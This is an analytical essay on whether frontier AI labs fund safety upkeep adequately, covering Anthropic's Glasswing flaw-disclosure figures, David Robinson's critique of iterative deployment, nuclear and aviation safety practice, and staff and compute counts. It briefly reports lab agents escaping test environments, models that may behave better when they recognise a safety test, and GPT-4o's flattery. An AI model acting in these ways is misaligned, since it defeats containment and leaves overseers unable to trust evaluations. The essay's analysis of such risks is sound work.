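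Claude now writes 90% of its own code, LeMagIT reported from Anthropic's October filing. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. If AI does a similar share of maintenance, a small maintenance staff isn't evidence that a lab neglects maintenance.

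OpenAI has said it expects models to do most security work soon. Brockman told Stratechery that the company had already used Astra to search its running systems for vulnerabilities and help patch them.

However, neither of Anthropic's figures separates upkeep from new work. Claude could write nearly all the code for new products while people still struggled to keep the safety tests current. More code also means more to maintain. According to Anthropic's filing, the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was over 45 times the 2024 level, so each engineer has far more to check, even with AI's help.

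Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, provides unusually detailed public data on whether repair keeps up when AI makes faults easier to find. Anthropic and its partners use Claude models to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic reports flaws in open-source programs to their maintainers, the people who look after the code, and publishes running totals. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

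| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number of reported flaws still waiting for a patch roughly tripled.

In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reports a less favorable count by a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck. The researcher found that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, while 4,866 more had gone to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 and 629 can both be right because 217 is the number of ledger entries with the status "fixed", while 629 is the number of reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Cornelißen also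 points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone. The larger number is probably the better guide to how many flaws maintainers have repaired.

Claude had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November. Outside security firms try to reproduce each one they receive, judge how serious it is and write a report. They had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step" and says it hasn't yet had the capacity to report some confirmed flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced free scans for projects that want them, with maintainers sorting through the findings themselves.

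This can be a lot of work for the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analyzed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Poireault.

AI can write patches too, but it may not yet write them reliably enough to clear the queue. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't break anything else. Both models had a low success rate, and some patches passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. However, the flaws were deliberately hard, and the result may already be out of date because both labs have since released stronger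 models.

Glasswing is also an imperfect comparison for a lab's own upkeep, because Anthropic can order its own engineers to repair a filter but can't make an outside maintainer fix anything. Patches also take time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger between September 8 and November 2, and many of those flaws might be too recent to have a fix. Careful checking seems to help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning project that verifies each flaw before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported.

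The automation argument also gives managers a new reason to put off maintenance, since a better model might soon do it for them. Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery asked him why OpenAI hadn't used its models to test its own defenses before the Hugging Face attack. Brockman replied that OpenAI had built a more secure test environment early in the year, and that AI always takes a little longer than expected to become good enough at a task. If he is right about the delay, a lab that waits for automation will put off maintenance for longer than it planned.

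An outsider would need to know how long a lab's own faults stay open, from first alert to checked fix, to judge whether automation is working. If that time fell while AI found more faults, the lab could reasonably say it needs few maintenance staff. But if the queue grew as Glasswing's has, the share of code that Claude writes would not show that maintenance was keeping up.

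## The case that repair after failure is not enough

David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the fall of 2026. In an October 3 essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he explained why he rejects the practice of releasing a system and then fixing what goes wrong. His objection would apply even to a lab that repaired every known fault within a week and put safety staff on every research team.

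### Robinson's argument

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Josh Marshall describes Robinson, who isn't a programmer, as a go-between who explained the models and their risks to the public, and says he joined in 2023 skeptical of both AI triumphalism and predictions of doom. His work there makes him a good source on how OpenAI prepares a launch, but he has less authority on how dangerous future models will be.

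Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. He grants that the company "has thrived by trial and error", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). But he argues that the method guarantees periodic failures, and that their scale grows as the systems become more powerful, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of his essay. As evidence, he cites OpenAI's failure to contain its own agents during testing in 2026. Anthropic's agents also got out of test environments that year.

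The argument depends on how fast a lab learns to prevent serious failures compared with how fast the damage from each failure grows, and neither rate is easy to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fixing past mistakes halves the chance of a serious failure with each generation of models, while the damage from one failure triples. The expected damage (the chance of a failure multiplied by its damage) then rises by half each generation, even though the lab learns from every mistake. If the damage from a failure grew by only half, expected damage would fall by a quarter.

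Averages also matter less if a single failure can't be undone. Robinson quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Christiano sees a serious risk that AI will soon cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control.

Robinson wants frontier labs to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, so that no single human mistake can lead to disaster. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes his phrase "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". According to 新智元, he proposes that labs borrow expertise from industries that already manage such hazards and that, before building much stronger models, they work out how to make models choose safely when nobody is watching. He says he never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of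 keeping planes in the air or reactors from melting down. He expects the pressure for change to come from outside, since staff who rush from launch to launch rarely get to consider major reforms.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). It told Reuters that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had already said that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace (Fortune, 2026, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*).

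Constantin reports that in the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed its safety tests. This example of prevention counts against any claim that the company only repairs things afterwards. But safety tests can stop a launch only over faults that someone thought to test for, and better monitoring mostly helps a lab notice failures sooner.

### Why the other two views don't answer him

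Robinson is closer to the critics who say that labs underfund maintenance than to those who say that labs build it into other work. Repenning and Sterman also wanted managers to prevent breakdowns, but their theory of the capability trap is about organizations that can recover from failure. Du Pont could survive years of pump failures and learn from them, and BP's refinery recovered after burning butane for eight years. More corrective maintenance, such as a larger team to roll back bad updates, would reduce how long the damage from a failure lasts without making the first failure less likely.

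Integration might let safety staff influence decisions earlier, but it wouldn't satisfy Robinson either. If he is right that almost nobody at OpenAI has run a hazardous system, moving the same people to different teams won't give them the knowledge they lack.

The three views suggest different responses to the GPT-4o episode. A critic of thin maintenance might hire more people to write tests, and a supporter of integration might put a test writer on the team that chose the reward signals. Robinson would presumably ask why one mistaken decision could change ChatGPT for all its users within days. He might want a slower rollout that stops at fixed points unless someone independent approves the next step.

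### Normal accidents and high reliability

Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether careful organization can make a hazardous technology safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Charles Perrow argued that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run it. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so quickly that people have little chance to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, and a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

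At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling. Two valves in a backup water system were also shut, probably since a test two days earlier, and a maintenance tag hid one of the lights indicating that they were shut. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the shut valves made little difference to the outcome but distracted the operators.

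Perrow distrusted redundancy, one of Robinson's main remedies, because backup systems add parts that can interact and may tempt people to take more risks. He wanted to abandon nuclear power but thought society could tolerate and improve aviation. Robinson's two models, nuclear power and aviation, are therefore very different under Perrow's theory, which might imply that an AI lab resembling a nuclear plant should be closed.

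Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied air traffic control, navy aircraft carriers and a Californian nuclear plant to learn why organizations with so many chances to fail failed so rarely. They called these high-reliability organizations. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) observes that such organizations can't learn about their worst hazards by trial and error, because the next error might leave no chance to try again. Robinson's essay makes much the same point about AI.

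Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned this research into advice for managers in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They argued that reliable organizations worry about small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to front-line work, prepare to recover from errors, and let the person who knows most decide, whatever that person's rank. In one of their examples, a sailor on a carrier reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. Officers diverted airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched, and the next day they formally commended him. Members of the "liars' club" that Repenning and Sterman described kept quiet about their problems instead.

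Weick and Sutcliffe's list includes recovery, so the research doesn't support prevention at the expense of repair. The research also has a selection problem, because the Berkeley group chose organizations with good records. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories on close calls with American nuclear weapons and concluded that Perrow's explained them better.

### Maintenance in nuclear power and aviation

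US nuclear plants employ their own mechanics, electricians and instrument technicians, and bring in hundreds of contractors during refueling shutdowns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which stations inspectors at the plants, once left most maintenance decisions to the owners. Its maintenance rule, published in 1991 and in force from 1996, made the owners responsible for the results.

Under that rule, an owner had to set performance goals for equipment that matters to safety, monitor it, and take corrective action when it fell short. The owner could skip the goals for equipment that preventive maintenance already kept reliable. At least every two years, the owner had to review the whole program and balance the failures that maintenance prevented against the time it kept equipment out of service. The NRC later required owners to assess the risk of a maintenance job before starting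 it. In 2008 it also limited workers who maintain important safety equipment to 72 work hours in any seven days.

The rule covered some equipment with no direct safety function if its failure could trigger an emergency shutdown. A similar approach at an AI lab would cover both the filters that flag conversations and the tools that reviewers use to read them.

Manufacturers, airlines and regulators work out the initial maintenance schedule for a new type of airliner before it enters service. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules require an airline to have an organization able to carry out the work. For jobs where a mistake could endanger the aircraft, someone other than the mechanic who did the work must inspect it. Only the inspectors' supervisors, or a manager in charge of both inspection and maintenance, may overrule an inspector's decision.

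OpenAI's head of safety likewise reports to an executive who also runs research, so its reporting line is more like an airline's than it first appears. The more important difference is that an aircraft stays on the ground until the inspector signs, whereas OpenAI could go ahead without the approval of the testers who felt that something was off about GPT-4o.

### How far the comparison holds

Preventive maintenance works best when engineers know how things fail. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines found in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978) that 89% of the aircraft components they studied gained nothing from a fixed age limit for overhaul or replacement. Many parts failed at random or soon after installation, so replacing them on schedule could do more harm than good. Airlines learned this only after years of keeping records, and no AI lab has a comparable history for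 a model it released last month.

Designs also change slowly in the older industries. A reactor can run for more than 40 years, and airlines still buy new versions of the Boeing 737, which first flew in 1967. Boeing gave the 737 MAX new flight-control software that could push the nose down based on one sensor's reading, and it contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Aviation's habits didn't stop Boeing from misjudging one new feature of a familiar plane, so those habits alone won't protect a lab that replaces its whole product within months.

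In response to Robinson, Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor and OpenAI researcher, compared AI's progress over a few years to a leap from the Wright brothers to planes that carry billions of people, according to 新智元. Aviation learned its safety lessons from accidents, but slowly enough to absorb them, and Barak thinks AI doesn't have that much time. This supports Robinson's case for caution more than his case for borrowing from aviation, because much of aviation's knowledge is specific to aircraft.

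Redundancy is also harder to achieve with AI. If two safeguards each miss one attack in 100 and fail independently, both miss one in 10,000. But if a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a weakness they share, both miss about one in 900, and the second safeguard adds much less protection than it seemed to. Two filters trained on similar data, or a model that monitors another built in the same way, could easily share a weakness. Nuclear engineers have the same problem with identical pumps, but they can buy pumps of a different design.

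The comparison works better for the systems around a model. Test environments, access permissions and shutdown procedures are ordinary engineering, and engineers know a good deal about how such systems fail. Someone from a nuclear plant could ask what happens if a tired employee misconfigures a test environment, and insist on a second barrier, without understanding how the model thinks. Robinson's first remedy therefore looks practical for containment even if it does little for alignment.

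### The defense of iterative deployment

OpenAI's long-standing defense is that some faults appear only in use. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) said that the company couldn't predict every way people would use or abuse its technology, however much it tested beforehand. GPT-4o's flattery is partly an example, but a sycophancy test before launch might have caught it. The episode therefore also shows how a lab can blame the limits of testing when it didn't write the relevant test.

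The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more general version of the defense in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that a society that allows no trial without a guarantee against error gives up knowledge that would make it safer. It also spends heavily on dangers that never arrive, which leaves less for the ones it didn't foresee. In his view, when people can't predict what will go wrong, they do better to improve their ability to recover. This argument suits AI rather well. Not knowing how AI systems will fail weakens the nuclear comparison, but it also makes it hard to plan every safeguard in advance. The argument is much less persuasive for errors too large to recover from, which are the errors that worry Robinson.

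According to 新智元, former colleagues of Robinson's disagreed with a prominent defender of iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, said the method might have made sense in the days of GPT-3 but no longer did. The pseudonymous commentator roon told Brundage he had nothing to regret because the method had been a huge success. Joshua Achiam, who spent almost nine years at OpenAI, agreed with Robinson that practices adequate a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. Brundage and roon could both be right, since a method that succeeded with weak systems can fail with strong ones.

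Nuclear power and aviation also learn from use. The NRC told plant owners to consider the industry's operating experience, and the FAA issues airworthiness directives, which legally require owners to correct unsafe conditions in aircraft already flying. Both industries do a great deal of work before release and keep making repairs afterward. A lab could do the same by giving a new model to a few users with limited permissions and widening access only as evidence accumulates. This would still be iterative deployment, but the errors would be smaller. It wouldn't help with accidents during training or testing, before any user has the model.

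To do more before release, labs also need tests that predict how a model will behave afterwards. Robinson doubts that they have such tests, because a model may recognize a safety test and behave better than it would elsewhere. If he is right, hiring safety engineers from other industries won't be enough, and under his second remedy labs would have to hold off on much stronger models until researchers solve the problem.

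## How much staff and computing power maintenance gets

No frontier lab appears to publish a maintenance budget, so outsiders have to work from related figures, such as total spending on chips or the number of people with safety jobs. Small figures alone don't settle much about whether labs underfund maintenance, because they would also be small if the work were built into research and products, where many of the people doing it would have other job titles.

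### What the accounts show

Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. It spent $8.945 billion on computing power and infrastructure, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That total doesn't show how much went to running the filters that read customers' messages, running the models that answer them, or training the next model.

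The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified his figures. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing power and owns part of the company. The breakdown lists costs by recipient, so it doesn't show whether the payments to Microsoft were for training models, running the chatbot or testing safety.

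The accounts are more useful for judging whether a lab could afford more maintenance. Parekh (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter, it made an operating profit of $974 million. At the end of June, it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion raised since its founding.

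One percent of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in that half-year is about $89 million. That would pay about 650 people for six months at $275,000 a year, roughly the salary The Next Web reported for the company's enforcement analysts. So if Anthropic has too few reviewers, a lack of money is probably not the reason.

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026). It has also committed about $800 billion to future computing power, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. A company still short of chips after spending that much has to take them from one use to give them to another. Maintenance that mostly needs people should therefore be easier to fund than maintenance that mostly needs chips.

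As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose, so its directors may pay for maintenance that earns no money.

### Counting safety staff

The most widely repeated staffing figure comes from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short digest of the column, gives her numbers as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and she compared investment in their jobs to a rounding error beside the money that goes into more powerful systems.

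Olson called her count of 373 a "rough estimate". According to Mentat, she didn't disclose her method or define a safety role, although alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. Trust and safety staff usually enforce a platform's rules, so their work is the closest of these to maintenance. If Olson counted mainly alignment researchers, her total might include hardly any maintenance staff.

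The split between companies suggests that she missed some people. Mentat cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If similar numbers went into the total, only about 170 remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. That looks low, since Anthropic alone has a Safeguards team and several groups that research future risks. A count based on job titles or team names would come out low because it would leave out people like an engineer on a training team who spends half the week writing safety tests. Defenders of integration have this kind of engineer in mind.

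A count of employees would also leave out contractors. And Olson's four companies don't include Meta.

Suppose she missed half of the safety staff, so the true number is 746. Suppose also that a fair comparison should exclude sales staff, because they don't build models. No lab's sales headcount is available, but sales jobs make up about 30% of current openings at Anthropic and OpenAI. If the same share applied to existing staff, 7,700 of the 11,000 would remain.

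| | Share of all 11,000 staff | Share of 7,700 without sales |
|---|---|---|
| 373 safety staff, as counted | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| 746, if the count missed half | 6.8% | 9.7% |

The share nearly triples from one corner of the table to the other. The 30% figure is probably too high, because sales teams have been growing quickly and so advertise more jobs relative to their size. A lower figure would bring the values in the right-hand column closer to those in the left.

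Even at 9.7%, about nine in ten of the remaining staff work on something else, so Olson is very likely right that dedicated safety jobs are a small minority. Maintenance jobs may not be, because they also include engineers who keep servers running or repair faults in ChatGPT, who wouldn't be counted as safety staff. If labs resemble the Swedish employers in the survey that put 70% of engineers in operations and maintenance, maintenance, broadly defined, could occupy most of their technical staff. The argument over neglect is about a narrower group, who maintain safeguards that paying customers don't see.

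A team's share of staff can also mislead when a company grows. Mentat notes that three days after the column appeared, OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its headcount. If it did and kept 200 safety staff, their share would fall by almost half without anyone losing a job. Whether they would then be overstretched depends on whether their work grows with the number of employees, users or models. Enforcement work seems most likely to grow with the number of users.

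### Whom the labs are hiring

Job advertisements are public and show where a company wants to grow. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analyzed the roles that leading labs had open in early March 2026. They did the work for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry.

Sales and related jobs, which Denain and Hutcheson call "go-to-market", grew from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic in about a year, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. These jobs were the largest category at both companies. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson give no share for safeguards or for trust and safety.

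Sales has gained the most in hiring, and research is a small category, which doesn't fit the idea that maintenance loses out mainly to research on new models. Compute spending does fit that idea, since a training run needs few people and many chips.

Some of the growth in sales hiring may be maintenance work. Jobs that help customers adopt AI, such as solutions architects and "forward deployed engineers", rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. These engineers fit a model into a customer's business, and some presumably keep it working when the customer's systems change, which is adaptive maintenance. If the commercial argument is right, labs will look after this kind of maintenance because customers pay for it.

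The nearest figure for safeguards comes from an anonymous website, *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), which categorized more than 3,000 job openings at 25 labs in May 2026. It lists 58 trust and safety openings at OpenAI, compared with 195 in go-to-market and 60 in hardware and chips. The 195 were 29% of OpenAI's openings, so the total was about 670, and trust and safety made up nearly 9% of it. That is more than twice the share of safety staff in Olson's count.

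The comparison could mean that OpenAI was expanding its enforcement staff faster than the rest of the company. It could also mean that the website defined the category more broadly than Olson did, or that people in these jobs don't stay long. Suppose a lab has 100 reviewers and 100 researchers, and reviewers leave after a year on average while researchers leave after four. To keep both teams the same size, the lab has to fill 100 reviewer jobs a year but only 25 researcher jobs. A lab whose enforcement staff were unhappy and kept leaving would then seem to be investing in enforcement.

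The website describes trust and safety at OpenAI as a requirement for government contracts rather than part of its mission. Job advertisements can't establish that, and a filter built to win a contract may catch fraud as well as one built for the mission.

Denain and Hutcheson also caution that one advertisement might lead to ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. Epoch AI has since begun a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, which its *Leading AI companies* shows as updated on November 25, 2026. A researcher could use such an archive to track how long each safeguards job stays posted and how often it returns. Repeated advertisements for the same job would suggest turnover, and new titles would suggest growth.

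### The Superalignment team's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a safety team called Superalignment and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured "to date", spread over four years. The team was meant to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, led it with the researcher Jan Leike.

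*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received that share. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it got far less, through the ordinary compute budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

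An April 2026 New Yorker investigation reported that the team got about 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. Older chips do less work, so if that figure counts chips, the team's share of the useful computing would have been smaller.

How badly OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise meant, and one source told Kahn that nobody ever explained this to the team. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI hadn't yet fallen behind when it closed the team in May 2024, but the closure made it unlikely that OpenAI would provide the rest.

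The words "to date" matter even more, because they tied the pledge to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company has acquired a great deal since. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. Suppose its supply was 100 units in the first year and tripled each year after that. On the most generous reading, the team would receive 20 units every year, which is 20% of the supply in the first year, about 7% in the second, 2% in the third and less than 1% in the fourth. OpenAI could therefore have kept the pledge and still given the team a tiny share of its computing power by 2027.

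But Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20% even of the July 2023 amount, so growth doesn't explain the first-year shortfall.

Five sources said the team's shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Another source said the shortage had been a problem from the start. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never went back to work at the company. The sources said his absence left the team without the only member who had enough influence to argue for its share.

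Sutskever formally left in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. This was the first of several such closures.

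OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike on X. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach based on "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and careful thought at each step. In practice, this meant more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on systems that didn't exist yet.

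The evidence that OpenAI missed its target is fairly strong. Kahn's sources were anonymous for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but there were six of them, and Leike complained publicly about the same problem. The New Yorker's figure also supports this conclusion. Its investigation drew on memos by Sutskever, who had been on the losing side of the board dispute, so its account of motives warrants more caution than its account of chips.

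All of this concerns safety research. The team looked for ways to control future systems. It didn't run filters, review flagged conversations or decide whether an update could launch. If executives moved the team's chips to testing current models, as Altman and Brockman's reply might imply, maintenance could have gained from the team's closure. Nobody has published figures that would show whether maintenance gained.

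Eleven months after promising rigorous testing, OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update without a test for sycophancy. The omission reflects badly on the new approach, but it doesn't suggest a shortage of chips, because putting a few hundred questions to a model and grading the answers for flattery takes very little computing power compared with training. The test did require someone to decide to write it and to let its result affect the launch.

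The case is more useful for showing how OpenAI allocated chips. A team that updated misuse tests would presumably have asked the same executives for extra compute. It might well have had more success, since executives want launches and a launch has to wait for its safety tests. No product depended on the Superalignment team's work, so executives could refuse it compute without delaying a launch that quarter. By that reasoning, maintenance that a launch depends on is fairly likely to get chips. Teams that retest a model already on sale or investigate a slow pattern of abuse hold up no launch, so they probably have about as much bargaining power as Superalignment had.

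### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from July 13 to July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development carried out by AI used about 12%. The 6% estimate is the closest thing to a current figure for safety's share of computing power. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs measure how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs allocate their compute.

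Anthropic's 6% is not directly comparable with the figures for OpenAI's broken promise, because the 6% is a share of research compute and OpenAI's pledge was a share of all the compute it had secured. The figures are also more than two years apart, so they don't establish that Anthropic gives safety three to six times as much.

The 6% presumably includes some work that isn't maintenance, such as research on new safety methods. It presumably also leaves out some maintenance, such as the filters that check customers' conversations, because those run when customers use the model and not during research.

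Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic uses half its chips for research and half to serve customers, and that filters take 4% of the customer half. Safety work in research would then use 3% of all the company's chips and filters another 2%, but the estimate would include only the 3%. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power of the activities it covers, which suggests that a safeguard can use far more than the filters in this example once a company applies it widely.

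Eight days is also a short period. Labs test heavily before a launch, and a large training run can use far more computing power than everything else, so the share could be quite different a month later. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data to verify safety practices and monitor key metrics like this one. Monthly figures checked by these evaluators would be much more informative, especially if they separated running existing safeguards from researching new ones.

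A lab can put a lot of effort into safety while using a small share of its chips for it. A person who reads a flagged conversation and decides whether to close the account uses almost no computing power. If a lab replaced that person with a model that did the job worse, the share of computing power going to safety would rise.

### Published research

A lab's publications are easier to count than its chips. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had published 59 posts on its research blog since 2016, and Anthropic had published 86 on its own since 2021. Google DeepMind's index listed 233 papers since 2023. When a language model sorts these by title into safety and other work, the share about safety rises over time at OpenAI, rises slightly at Google DeepMind and falls clearly at Anthropic.

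The result is surprising given Anthropic's reputation, and it may only reflect where the company publishes. Much of Anthropic's safety research appears only on a separate alignment site, whose posts aren't among the 86. The companies' margins of error also overlap, so any ranking of them is doubtful.

Publication counts can misrepresent how labs divide their effort, because labs rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, which rivals could use. They have less reason to hide safety research, so its share of publications can greatly exceed its share of effort. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its language models, which lowers safety's share of its publications but doesn't show how it divides its work on those models. The effort behind a blog post also varies, from perhaps two people working for a month to twenty working for a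 year.

Publication counts are a very poor measure of maintenance work. When Anthropic replaced its influence-operations test in September 2026, it described the change in a few paragraphs of a system card. Enforcement teams also have good reason not to publish how they catch people. If a lab moved ten researchers from writing alignment papers to repairing filters, it would publish less about safety even though it was doing more maintenance.

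### How much would be enough

If a lab did report spending 4% of its budget on maintenance, nobody could call that too little without some idea of the right amount. An industry average wouldn't help much, because it would also be low if every lab neglected maintenance. A high figure wouldn't be reassuring either, because the money might be spent on fixing breakdowns, as it was at Du Pont.

In principle, a lab spends enough on maintenance when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm. Applying this rule requires an estimate of the harm, which depends heavily on whose harm is counted. Spending a dollar to prevent three dollars of fraud against strangers benefits society but may lose the lab money. Two people could therefore accept the same figures and still disagree about whether the lab underfunds enforcement.

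Estimating staff needs from the workload is more practical. Anthropic reportedly banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and received 52,000 appeals. If a person spends 15 minutes on each appeal, the appeals take 13,000 hours. A full-time employee works about 1,000 hours in half a year, so 13 people could handle them. If a person also spends five minutes checking each ban, that adds about 121,000 hours and requires another 121 people.

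So Anthropic would need between 13 and 134 people for these two tasks, depending on how much it trusts its software to ban accounts without human review. The upper figure is more than a third of the safety staff that Olson counted at four companies. The estimate leaves out warnings, investigations of organized abuse, and cases the filters never flagged. A lab could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing how many bans get human review and how long each review takes, and neither figure would help abusers much.

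The same method works for refreshing evaluations. For example, if a lab had 40 safety tests, each needed replacing once a year, and each replacement took two people one month, the lab would need about seven people for this work. These figures are hypothetical, but a lab would know its real numbers. An outsider who learned that the lab had only two people on the work could reasonably call it understaffed, whatever share of the company they represented.

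David Robinson would object that such a calculation only measures the resources needed to keep up with familiar kinds of failure. It leaves out failures that a lab must not allow even once, so he could accept every number in it and still think the lab should delay its next model. Staff counts don't address that objection. They are relevant to the disagreement between the other two views, but information is missing on how many hours people spend on upkeep, whatever their job titles, and how much of that work remains unfinished.

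## Whether maintenance carries less pay and standing

A team's standing doesn't always match its funding or pay. A lab can fund a team well but ignore it when deciding whether to launch a model, or offer modest salaries on a team that many employees want to join. Salaries are fairly easy to compare because labs list them in job advertisements. Researchers mostly have to study standing by asking people what their colleagues respect and what their managers reward. They have done this mainly at ordinary technology companies, so the results are only indirect evidence about frontier labs.

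### Model work and data work

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people building AI for uses such as cancer detection, road safety and wildlife protection. The interviews took place between May and July 2020. Twenty-three participants worked in India, 16 in the US and 14 in East or West Africa, and just over half were at startups.

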